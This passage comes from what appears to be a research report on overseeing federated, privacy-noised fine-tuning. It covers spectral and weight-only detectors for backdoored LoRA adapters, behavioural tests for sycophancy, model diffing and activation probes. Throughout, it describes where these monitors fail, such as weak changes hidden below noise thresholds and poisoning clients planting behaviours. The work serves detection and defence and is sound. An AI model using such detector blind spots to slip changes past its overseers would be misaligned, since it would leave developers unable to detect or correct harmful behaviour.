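The candidate directions don't need to be accurate. A list of 10,000 still beats the squared-length test if its closest entry has a cosine similarity of more than about 0.05 with the true direction.

A long list of candidate directions is more vulnerable to harmless drift. If all thousand clients send identical updates for an unrelated task, the drift along one direction is typically about 0.3, but the largest drift among 10,000 unrelated directions would be about 1.2. That is slightly more than what a hundred carriers contribute, and it recurs in every round if the updates don't change. An overseer would therefore have to estimate the ordinary drift along every candidate direction.

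Perin and colleagues' method makes it fairly easy to build the list for familiar behaviours, but a list does not help an overseer find a behaviour that nobody has described.

### Changes with a simple structure

An overseer who doesn't know the direction may still guess what kind of change to look for, because training often changes a weight matrix mainly in a few directions. The simplest case is a rank-one change, a column multiplied by a row, like the small adapter in the first section.

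A singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size. The sizes are the matrix's singular values, and the unit-length column and row in each piece are the corresponding singular vectors. An overseer can decompose a noisy matrix and check whether the largest piece is bigger than noise alone would produce.

Consider a matrix with m rows and n columns (n here is not the number of clients), with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on each entry. If the matrix is large and contains only noise, its largest singular value is close to

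σ(√m + √n),

which is called the noise edge. Now add a rank-one change of size λ. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, prove that in the limit of large matrices the largest singular value moves away from the edge only if

λ > σ(mn)^¼.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the noise edge is 128σ and the threshold is 64σ. A change whose singular value λ is above the threshold produces a singular value of λ + 4,096σ²/λ in the noisy matrix. Because the noise adds to it, the change can be visible even when λ is below the edge.

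| Size of the change (λ) | Largest singular value | Cosine between true and observed singular vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 32σ | 128σ | 0 |
| 64σ | 128σ | 0 |
| 70σ | 128.5σ | 0.41 |
| 80σ | 131σ | 0.60 |
| 128σ | 160σ | 0.87 |
| 256σ | 272σ | 0.97 |

The last column follows from √(1 − (64σ/λ)²). Below the threshold, the leading singular vectors are effectively random. Just above it, they contain some information about the change, but λ must reach about 128σ before they show clearly what changed.

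Assuming that the change is rank-one therefore helps, but much less than knowing its direction. If the shift is confined to this one matrix, detecting it requires an s of 3.6 when the direction is known. The spectral test requires somewhat more than 64, and the squared-length test requires about 132 to reach three standard deviations.

*Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) uses the noise edge to separate signal from noise in the weight changes left by fine-tuning, and notes that the edge depends only on σ and the shape of the matrix. Ordinary fine-tuning requires estimating σ, but an overseer of private training can calculate it from z, C and the number of rounds.

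### The threshold in an adapter

LoRA factors are long and thin. For a 4,096 by 8 factor, the threshold is about 13.5σ and the edge about 67σ. The theorem assumes that both dimensions are large, so the cutoff is less sharp with only eight columns. Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning*, argue that the formulas are still accurate in practice because the long dimension is often in the thousands. The formulas apply to B and A separately, because the noise in the product BA is no longer independent from entry to entry.

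The 10 million parameters of the running example would fill about 305 such factors. If a thousand carriers push the same way for 500 rounds, s reaches 224. If this push is spread evenly over the 305 factors as a rank-one change in each, it is 12.8σ per factor, just under the threshold, so the overseer would see nothing unusual in any single factor. The squared-length test would detect the change at 11 standard deviations, but only if the model learned nothing else.

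If a quarter of the factors carry the whole behaviour, each one changes by about 25.6σ and the largest singular value rises to about 69σ. The formulas of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi then give a cosine of 0.96 between the observed short singular vector and the true one, which shows which of the adapter's eight channels changed. The cosine for the long vector is only 0.36. In B, the long vector describes the change in the layer's output, so the overseer would learn that something had changed but little about the effect of the change.

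### The main task stands out first

Researchers trying to train better models have tested these predictions on gradients with real privacy noise. In *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026) measured the effective rank (roughly the number of directions that make up most of a matrix) of gradients in an image classifier. At ε = 4, noise raised the effective rank from about 11 to about 197. Their remedy keeps the noisy gradient's singular vectors and sets all the singular values to one, so it helps only if those vectors still contain signal.

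In simulations based on the classifier's measured singular values, the leading singular vector had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with its noise-free counterpart when each step used 256 examples, and at least 0.99 with 1,024 or more. In training, the remedy began to help at about 1,024 examples per step on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 categories and a weaker gradient signal, it needed between 4,096 and 8,192 examples. Adding clients to a federated round should help an overseer in the same way, because it reduces the noise in the average.

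Dadsetan and Rudzicz worked with language models, including Qwen and Llama models of up to 4 billion parameters. After clipping the gradients and adding noise, they cleaned a layer's gradient only if its largest singular value was at least 2% above the noise edge. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this threshold corresponds to a change of about 78σ. On a film-review task, the cleaned gradients were on average closer to the noise-free ones throughout training, and the models learned faster.

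These results show that some structure survives clipping and noise in language models, but it comes mostly from the task the developers wanted the model to learn. A weak behaviour would be one of the smaller components, which are the first to fall below the threshold. A behaviour above the threshold can still be hard to isolate. The recovery condition that Shanmugam and colleagues use compares the noise with the gap between the two largest singular values, and a behaviour whose singular value is close to another's would tend to be mixed with it.

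### Inspecting adapters without noise

Weight inspection can work well when there is no noise. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) subtracts a base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version and decomposes the difference. The method takes the top 20 singular vectors from each of two matrices per layer and records how strongly the model's activations align with them on normal inputs. It then flags any input whose alignment falls outside the recorded range.

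The method was tested on models with backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model misbehave when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Without examples of the trigger, it flagged 93% to 100% of triggered outputs, with fewer than 1% false alarms. It also found training priorities in popular open models, such as emoji use and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

This is close to what a blind search would ideally do for an overseer. However, in one of the case studies, the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts was the twelfth singular vector of its matrix. Noise could easily hide that vector while leaving the first one visible.

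Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, never run the model. For each of four attention matrices in one layer, they compute five features of BA:

- the largest singular value
- the norm, or overall length
- concentration, the largest singular value divided by the sum of all of them
- entropy, which is high when the singular values are similar
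- kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are extreme

A logistic regression combines the 20 numbers into a score. For each of three model families, it was fitted on 400 benign and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested on 50 new ones of each kind. It classified all the test adapters correctly, although only 1% to 5% of the backdoored adapters' training data was poisoned. With only 50 benign test adapters per family, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%.

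No single feature was nearly as good. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the four matrices, the largest singular value had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.65 and kurtosis had one of 0.79 to 0.98, depending on the model family. A separate detector was fitted for each family, on the assumption that attackers make no effort to evade it.

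*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found that a feature that detects backdoors in one model can be much less reliable in a larger model from the same family. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, concentration features were close to chance, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64, but the variation in norm between an adapter's matrices perfectly separated 30 backdoored adapters from four clean ones. On a 7-billion-parameter model, none of the 19 features tested exceeded an AUC of 0.70, and the random seed used in training affected the weights more than the backdoor did. The backdoor's average effect on the best feature was about four times the variation between clean adapters at 1.5 billion parameters, but only about a quarter of it at 7 billion.

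### Paul's experiment with training objectives

Backdoors are deliberate and narrow, so they may be a poor model for sycophancy. Paul (2026) studied a closer case in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, using 38 adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Ten were healthy. Others came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but Paul reversed the preferences so that the model learned to favour harmful or unhelpful answers. Paul built ten more without training, by converting activation directions into adapter weights. Six of these were meant to weaken refusals and four to make the model sycophantic.

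A classifier based on singular values and vectors separated healthy from altered adapters with an AUC of 1.00. It did equally well on every pair of categories compared, including the two reversed preferences, whose training differed only in the data. The test sets had only two to five adapters per category, so the perfect scores are less precise than they look.

The classifier then failed completely on adapters made by another method. After training on healthy and DPO adapters, it rated every adapter built from activation directions, including the four sycophancy adapters, as healthier than every DPO adapter (AUC 0.00). It had learned to recognise the traces of DPO. Paul's explanation is that DPO builds up changes in many directions, while converting an activation direction into an adapter produces a nearly rank-one change.

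This result is weaker evidence than it seems. The converted refusal adapters produced incoherent, repetitive text at every strength tested, so the reversal may reflect a fault in how they were built. Paul also says that training a measurably sycophantic adapter would need preference data that separates agreeableness from honesty, and that no public dataset provides it. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether sycophancy learned from users' approval would be visible in the weights.

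An overseer probably should not reuse a detector from another setting, because federated training averages and clips updates and adds noise, which makes it another method of producing an adapter. A detector would need examples from simulated federated runs with the same settings as the real run.

### What noise would do to these features

The table shows the five features for a 4,096 by 8 factor that contains only noise. If A stays frozen at random starting values, the singular values of BA are nearly those of B multiplied by a constant, so concentration and entropy are almost the same for BA as for B.

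| Feature | Value for pure noise | Effect on a weak change |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | about 67σ | Hides changes below about 13.5σ |
| Norm | about 181σ | A change of 12.8σ raises it to only 181.5σ |
| Concentration | about 0.13 | Stays near the minimum of 1/8 |
| Entropy | about 2.08 | Stays near the maximum, ln 8 |
| Kurtosis | 3 | Moves towards 3, the Gaussian value |

Noise fills all eight directions almost equally, which lowers concentration and raises entropy. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that backdoored adapters have high concentration and low entropy, so noise makes a backdoored adapter look benign on these two features. Noise also increases the largest singular value and the norm, which could push a detector's score the other way. An uncalibrated detector might miss every backdoored adapter or flag every adapter, depending on how it weights the features.

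Independent noise reduces kurtosis especially fast, because the excess over 3 shrinks with the square of the signal's share of the total variance. If the noise has ten times the variance of the signal, an excess of 3 falls to 3/121, or about 0.025. Differences in norm between matrices also shrink, because noise adds the same variance to every entry. In Lelle's smaller model, the highest-scoring clean adapter and the lowest-scoring backdoored one were only about 1% apart on the best feature, so a little noise could erase the gap.

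Clipping does less damage. It lowers the largest singular value and the norm of a client's update but leaves the other three features unchanged. It affects the shape of the sum only by changing the clients' relative weights.

One experiment seems to contradict this pessimism. *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduces a classifier trained on adapters' raw weights, and tests whether an attacker could hide a backdoor by adding Gaussian noise. The classifier still caught every backdoored adapter when the noise was scaled to six times the standard deviation of the weights, although that much noise cut the model's ordinary accuracy from 97% to 65%. But the paper reports only missed backdoors for this test, so a classifier that flagged every noisy adapter, including the benign ones, would have got the same result. The experiment also involved no clipping.

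No published test appears to have tried a weight-only behaviour detector on adapters trained with both clipping and privacy noise. The conclusion that such detectors would miss a weak behaviour is therefore inferred from the mathematics and from noise-free experiments. It applies to an overseer who sees only noisy sums. An overseer inside the server who sees the exact sum could use the detectors unchanged, though they would still have the weaknesses that Lelle and Paul found.

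An overseer could also reduce some of those weaknesses. The server often chooses the starting values of A, so the overseer can train reference adapters from the same values, which would remove part of the seed variation that caused problems for Lelle's detector. The overseer can also choose features that tolerate noise. Paul's classifier relied most on direction, comparing each adapter's leading singular vectors with those of an average healthy adapter, but singular vectors taken from a noisy matrix are nearly random below the threshold. The overseer can avoid this problem by fixing a direction in advance from clean reference adapters and measuring the noisy sum along it, which requires no decomposition.

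## Can testing the aggregated model reveal what its weights do not?

An overseer who holds the shared model can run it on chosen prompts and judge the answers. The answers contain no information that the weights lack, but they are far easier to interpret, because the overseer can check for flattery directly without knowing v. Testing can also catch effects that inspecting each client's data would miss. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) discusses sycophancy that emerges from the combined structure of preference data rather than from any single example.

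### Tests use up no privacy budget

Under the post-processing property of differential privacy, anything someone calculates from a private result without going back to the clients' data has the same privacy guarantee as that result.

To prove this, let M(D) be the trained model and f a test that turns a model into a score. The score lies in a set S exactly when M(D) lies in the set of models that f maps into S. The differential-privacy guarantee holds for every set of models, including this one, so the score satisfies it with the same ε and δ. The argument still works if the model samples its answers at random, because that randomness doesn't depend on the clients. ε and δ therefore stay the same however many prompts the test uses.

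This applies only if the overseer tests the model after the server has added noise to the aggregate, and uses prompts that don't come from clients' conversations.

The guarantee also still limits what tests reveal about one client. In the running example, no set of prompts can exceed the 9.2% limit on detecting a phone that takes part once.

### How many prompts does a test need?

Suppose one model gives sycophantic answers to 20% of prompts, and the overseer wants to know whether another does so 22% of the time. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size (the power). If each model answers its own random set of n prompts, the requirement is

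n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 is the two-sided threshold for 5% significance, and the 0.84 is the extra margin for 80% power. This gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1716) / 0.0004, or about 6,500 prompts per model. It is a special case of a formula that Miller (2024) gives in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

Detecting larger changes takes far fewer prompts. About 350 per model would be enough to detect the rise from 20% to 29% in the earlier example of training on approval. In one experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used 3,328 answers per model, and the baseline rate of inappropriate agreement was 37.9%. With that baseline and number of answers, an unpaired test can detect a difference of about 3.3 percentage points.

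Much of the uncertainty comes from differences between prompts, since some produce flattery from almost any model. If both models answer the same prompts, this variation largely cancels, and only the prompts on which they behave differently matter. Let g be the share of prompts on which only the new model is sycophantic, and h the share on which only the old one is. The variance in the formula becomes g + h − (g − h)².

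| How the models' answers relate | g | h | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 17.6% | 15.6% | 6,500 |
| Different on 10% of prompts | 6% | 4% | 1,950 |
| Different on 4% of prompts | 3% | 1% | 780 |

The overseer can also ask each question several times and average the results. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that controlled experiments with paired questions and averaged answers can detect differences several times smaller.

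These figures assume independent prompts. Miller found that the true standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Kaplan (2026) found in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that similarity between paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. At a factor of three, 6,500 paraphrases would give about as much precision as 2,200 independent prompts.

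Judging errors can also increase the number of prompts needed. Kaplan's automatic judge recognised 77% of known harmful medical answers and wrongly flagged none of the correct ones. If a sycophancy judge had the same error rates, a true rise from 20% to 22% would appear as a rise from 15.4% to 16.9%, and the unpaired test would need about 9,000 prompts per model.

### Choosing a model to compare with

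Comparing the aggregated model with the base model does not isolate the effect of harmful training data, because the two differ in several ways at once. Fine-tuning can change behaviour even when the data contains nothing objectionable. Kaplan trained two open models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Training Llama 3.1 8B only on correct answers lowered its refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points. Kaplan therefore measured the effect of the harmful answers against the model trained only on correct ones.

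Sycophancy can shift in the same incidental way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models to emphasise or suppress 20 randomly chosen values. Emphasising "self-expression" produced more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it, while emphasising "realistic expectations" produced less.

Privacy noise may cause a further shift. Sarwar and Dipta (*FedMentor*, 2025) trained small models on mental-health data with and without noise in the clients' LoRA updates. For a 350-million-parameter model, the share of safe outputs fell with noise from 99% to 94% on one dataset and rose from 93% to 95% on another. All the federated rates are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 outputs per measurement, so chance could explain much of both differences. Still, an overseer can't assume that noise leaves behaviour unchanged.

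A good control is a second model trained on public conversations with the same clipping norm, noise multiplier, and number of clients and rounds. Any remaining difference between the two models then comes mainly from the clients' data and from chance. Chance includes the noise draws, which differ between runs, so the overseer needs several control runs to measure how much the sycophancy rate varies.

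That variation limits how small a rise the test can detect. Suppose its standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points. Even with unlimited prompts and many control runs, the overseer would need a true rise of about 2.8 × 1.5 = 4.2 points for 80% power. With only one control run, it would need about 5.9 points. The overseer would usually miss a rise from 20% to 22%.

An overseer inside the server could remove much of this variation by using the same noise draws in the control run. But anyone who has those draws can subtract the noise from the released sums, so the server would have to keep the draws secret and delete them afterwards.

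### Reasoning can hide a change

The test's settings can matter as much as its size. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and operators can shorten this step or switch it off to save time and money. Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B with and without this step on 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether it would decline resources or powers that its task didn't require. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable answers, compared with the model trained on correct advice.

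| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the smallest change the test could detect was about 3 points, so the model trained on 75% harmful answers passed, though the same weights did far worse with reasoning off. In a separate run, 256 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) reduced the change at 75% harmful answers from 20.9 points to 4.7.

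When Kaplan scored the reasoning itself, fewer than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, so the reasoning did not simply disguise bad intentions. The gap between responses with and without reasoning may exist because training on plain questions and answers mainly changed how the model responds without reasoning. The test questions did not measure sycophancy, but federated training on ordinary chat could create the same gap, so an overseer should test with reasoning both on and off.

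Combining too many behaviours into one score can also hide a change. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of the seven shifted clearly.

### Comparing activations

Behavioural tests detect only what their designers thought to test for. Model diffing instead compares two models to look for any changes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing the models' activations on text unrelated to the fine-tuning.

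They run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of web text and record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each of the five positions, they average the difference between the two models' activations across the samples. If one activation averages 0.40 in the original and 0.55 in the fine-tuned model, its entry in the difference is 0.15.

They interpret this list of differences in two main ways. Patchscope inserts the list at the last token of a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated words, and records which words the model predicts next. Steering scales the differences up and adds them to the activations while the model answers ordinary requests. When they steered a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

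Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers had trained one of these models on number sequences that gave it a liking for cats, and the others on false facts, harmful advice or a word-guessing game. An AI agent tried to work out the purpose of the training, with or without the results from the activations.

| What the agent had | Broad purpose found | Specific details found |
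|---|---|---|
| Activation results, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation results, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The traces seem to come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking cakes, the model can lower its error by always representing something about baking, even at the start of an unrelated web page. When Minder and colleagues replaced the activations in that direction with the original model's, the fine-tuned model got worse at predicting its training text.

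The researchers then mixed ordinary web text into the data used to train models on false facts. Adding one web sample for every ten fine-tuning samples weakened the traces substantially, and in a small Llama model reduced them to the baseline. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade fell below the level that counts as finding the broad purpose. Two of the three models still learned the false facts fairly well, so the traces can fade while much of what the model learned remains. Broad fine-tuning for chat left few or no traces.

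### Does a federation resemble a mixture?

A sum of updates from a thousand phones is a mixture, because it combines conversations about recipes, homework and divorce, with no common subject. In the running example, the behaviour is also only a tiny part of each update. The results for broad chat training are therefore probably a better guide than the 91% success rate for narrow training.

However, clients that share no topic might still share a habit. If nearly all of them reward agreement, agreement is a constant feature of the training data and, under the overfitting explanation, could leave a trace. A federation of hospitals is closer to narrow fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues found weaker but partly detectable traces in models adapted to a particular field. In a hospital federation, the most readable trace would probably be about medicine and could obscure a smaller change in how the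 model treats patients' opinions.

The experiments also did not add privacy noise. Averaging over 10,000 texts reduces the variation between texts, but it can't remove the effect of noise in the weights, because the weights are the same for every text. The overseer would have to compare the result with the activation differences of control models.

An alternative is to give both models many prompts and ask another language model to describe how the answers differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that an improved version of this approach did about as well as a method based on interpretable features in the activations, and usually described the differences more abstractly. The approach may therefore suit sycophancy better than a list of words would, since "more agreeable with users" is an abstract difference. Tools that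 translate activations directly into sentences are less dependable. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that they remain prone to vague or hallucinated descriptions.

### Where sycophancy sits in a model

An overseer looking for sycophancy may benefit from knowing which part of the model to examine. Language models process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a block called an MLP transforms the information at each token.

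Noël's *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* traces sycophancy to the largest singular directions of one MLP weight matrix in ten of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Noël's *Belief Without Justification* reports that compressing those directions lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, and that amplifying them raised it by 18 points on neutral prompts. In the eleventh model, Mistral-7B-v0.3, sycophancy was spread across the matrix's singular directions and the edit failed.

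Noël's method identifies the layer from the weights alone, so an overseer could use it before federated training begins. Concentrating the change in one place would even make it easier for weight-only detectors to find. If a hundred carriers pushed on a single adapter factor for 500 rounds, the change would reach about 22σ, above the 13.5σ threshold.

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) locate the behaviour elsewhere. They studied factual questions that a model answers correctly until the user suggests a wrong answer. Layer by layer, they copied activations from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it, to find where this restored the correct answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few early attention heads carry the opinion to the position where the model will answer, starting around layer 12. The model only starts retrieving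 its answer at layer 17. Switching off a small set of these heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on questions without a user's opinion. In Mistral and Gemma models, the signal was spread over more heads.

Yang and colleagues found that steering worked best at layer 15, 13 or 12 in three other models. They say they can't show that the representation belongs to only one layer.

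These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an opinion passes through several stages before it changes an answer, and interfering with any one of them may be enough to stop it. Noël's results therefore show where an edit works in a finished model, but not where training on clients' feedback would change the weights. An overseer who monitored only that matrix could miss a change in the early attention heads.

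### A direction that controls sycophancy may not measure it

An overseer could train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to predict whether an answer is sycophantic. Probes can be extremely accurate on the examples researchers build for them. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.6% accuracy for a probe in the middle of Gemma-3-4B, on cases where a user challenges a correct answer.

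A probe's accuracy does not show that the model uses what the probe detects. MLP probes reached 97.3% accuracy, but when the model's answers were challenged, steering along the probes' directions lowered answer accuracy from 42.6% to 39.6%. Steering a small set of attention heads raised that accuracy to 53.6%. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) describes a similar mismatch. When a prompt invited sycophancy, one attention head's focus shifted more than any other's, but removing that head had almost no effect on the output.

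The reverse problem, in which a direction changes a model's behavior but can't be used to detect it, is more serious for measurement. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found a direction that could reduce agreement with false claims to 33% while agreement with correct facts stayed at 78%. Yet activations from both kinds of agreement lined up with that direction almost equally, with a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97, so an overseer could not have used it to tell them apart.

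Other directions mix sycophancy with different traits. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) steered a model along a direction for emotional arousal, and the model's agreement with users' political views ranged from 61% to 84%. Higher arousal also made models refuse fewer harmful requests. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) describes graded examples in which the more obvious traits, such as flattery and positive sentiment, rose by about 0.83 points per level on a five-point scale. Conformity with the user's beliefs rose by only 0.15, so a direction learned from such examples might mostly measure tone.

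Activation readings can mislead without a control, as Kaplan's show. Training Qwen on correct medical advice did not make its behaviour worse, but it moved the power-seeking reading by about twice the additional shift from harmful advice. Readings also differed by up to about 20% of the full effect between training runs on the same data.

Whether probes or text-based detection works better depends on the model. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found that probes did better by 15.2 percentage points in one reasoning model and worse by 8.7 points in another. Reading activations is probably most useful as a warning method that takes little compute and helps the overseer decide where to run more behavioural tests. The overseer should also refit its probes during training. Fel and colleagues found that a probe can stop working when developers train a model against it, and that a refitted probe can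 usually detect the concept again.

### What central test prompts miss

A test on the server can also miss a change in behavior if too few of its prompts cover the affected topic. Suppose sycophancy rises from 20% to 60%, but only in conversations about stopping medication, which make up 1% of the test prompts. The overall rate rises by 0.4 percentage points, and an unpaired test would need about 158,000 prompts per model to detect it. If the overseer tested only prompts about stopping medication, about 20 per model would be enough.

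The form of the conversation matters as well as its topic. Chen and colleagues found that asking "Are you sure?" triggers different attention heads from naming a preferred answer, so a model's behavior could change under one kind of pressure and not the other. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) cites evidence that single-turn tests can understate how persistent sycophancy is in real use. Such tests would miss, for example, a model that gives way only on the fourth challenge.

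Different tests can give opposite results. Yang and colleagues found that instruction tuning made the open model Tülu 3 less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure, with the rate falling from 59.0% to 50.9%, but raised its agreement with users' opinions from 72.1% to 84.8%. People also disagree about individual cases. *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026) cites a survey in which 94.3% of experts called AI sycophancy a problem, but their ratings of single cases had an agreement score of only 0.184, where 1 would be perfect. Kaplan argues that a judge with consistent biases can still detect a change between two models, unless the change consists entirely of things the judge misses.

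An average can also hide differences between groups of users. If sycophancy rises by 10 percentage points for a fifth of users and falls by 2.5 points for the rest, the overall rate doesn't change. The overseer can look for such differences by varying the user's description in otherwise identical prompts. One of the benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used begins each prompt with a short biography. But to detect a rise from 20% to 22% in each of 20 groups, with a 5% chance of any false alarm across all the groups, the overseer would need about 12,400 unpaired prompts per group for each model. The overseer must also guess which groups matter, and real users may reveal who they are through dialect or past conversations instead of a biography.

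Personal adapters are beyond the reach of any central test. In some systems each device adds its own small adapter to the shared model and never uploads it. The user then talks to a model with weights

W₀ + shared change + personal change,

and the server has only the first two terms. A shared model that passes every test could become a flatterer on the phone of someone who rewards flattery. The overseer can train imitation personal adapters on invented users and see how readily the shared model gives way, but measuring what actually happened would require a test that runs on the device.

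## If the noise hides a behaviour, does it also keep it out of the model?

The noise that hides a behaviour from the overseer also goes into the model, so a push towards sycophancy that is too weak to stand out from the noise may also be too weak to matter. This argument is good when a few clients push briefly, but it fails for a mild habit that many clients share over hundreds of rounds. Training on users' approval would probably produce that kind of habit.

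### The reassuring argument

In one round of the running example, a hundred carriers together move the sum along v by 1, and the noise moves it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The server divides the sum by 1,000, so the carriers move the model by about 0.001, and the noise typically moves it by a similar amount. Even without carriers, the noise would move the model at least 0.001 towards sycophancy in 16% of rounds, so a developer who accepts the noise has already accepted changes of this size.

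The detection index s is the ratio of the movement caused by the push to the movement caused by the noise. It therefore measures both how visible the push is and how much movement it adds relative to the noise.

The argument still works if the model responds to the push in a complicated way. Take two training runs that are identical except for the carriers' push. Averaged over the noise, the push can change the probability of any outcome by at most

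2Φ(s/2) − 1.

Clients affect the model's answers only through the noisy sums, so the limit also applies to outcomes such as the model endorsing a particular false belief. For ten carriers in one round, s is 0.1, and they can change the probability of such an outcome by at most 4 percentage points. If no test of the sums can detect the carriers, users can't notice their effect either.

A push that is hard to detect can still be stronger than this. At s = 1, a test with 1% false positives detects the carriers only 9% of the time, yet the limit is 38 points. The real change would usually be much smaller than the limit, but failing to detect the carriers doesn't prove that.

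The argument also assumes that the overseer's measurements and the model contain the same noise. If the server gave the overseer noisy figures but built the model from the exact sum, the noise would hide the push from the overseer without diluting it in the model.

### A steady push outgrows the noise

The table shows how far ten carriers per round move the model along v, compared with the standard deviation of the movement that independent noise causes.

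| Rounds | Movement from carriers | Movement from noise | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 25 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.022 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

The carriers' push is smaller than the noise for the first hundred rounds and larger from then on. An overseer who adds up the rounds sees s grow too, so the behaviour becomes easier to detect as its influence grows. This no longer holds if the overseer checks each round on its own. With thirty carriers per round and a threshold set for a 1% chance of any false alarm in 500 rounds, the separate checks have only about a 3.5% chance of raising an alarm. After those 500 rounds, the carriers have moved the model 6.7 times as far as the noise typically would.

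An overseer can rely even less on correlated noise of the kind Google used for Gboard to dilute the behaviour. That noise largely cancels out of the final model, but the effect of the updates that teach the behaviour remains.

### A poor estimate of v

A poor estimate of v lowers the index that the overseer measures, but the carriers still move the model by the full amount. For example, the estimate from 1,000 realistic mock clients had a cosine of only 0.22 with the true direction. If all thousand real clients push in one round, they move the model ten times as far along v as the noise typically does, but the overseer measures an index of only 2.2 and raises an alarm 45% of the time.

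### From 3 to 116

The gap is widest for a behaviour that nobody has thought of. A push with s = 3 is clearly larger than the noise along its own direction, but a blind search based on the length of the sum can detect it only when s is about 116 or more.

With a hundred carriers per round, s reaches 3 after nine rounds, when the carriers have moved the model by 0.009. It reaches 116 after about 13,400 rounds, when they have moved it by 13.4. The distance has grown about 1,500-fold, but s has grown only about 39-fold because the noise has grown too.

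How much this matters to users depends on how strongly the model responds to movement along v. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that sycophancy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, entirely because of the noise. One standard deviation of noise along v can then account for at most 1.5 points. If the response is roughly linear, a push with s = 3 adds at most 4.5 points, and one with s = 10 adds at most 15. The blind search would miss both, but a behavioural test with the right prompts could easily find the larger one.

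### Clipping and noise as defences

Researchers have mostly studied clipping and noise as protection against clients that deliberately plant a behaviour. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. In one set of tests, a bad client in every round tried to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Most honest updates had a length below 2, and clipping updates at 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on the main task. When clipping at 5 failed to stop it, adding a little noise helped. The researchers chose the amount of noise to limit attacks, and say that privacy would normally need much more.

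Other early results were less encouraging. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports that clipping and noise strong enough to stop a planted behaviour also greatly reduced the model's accuracy, and that the behaviour could survive when 50 of 1,000 participants in a round tried to plant it. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) found that clipping cut the success rate of a planted behaviour from 90% to 26% on CIFAR-10 images, but only to between 60% and 70% on three text tasks using Reddit comments. When each client also added its own, stronger noise, the rates on Reddit fell to between 43% and 55%.

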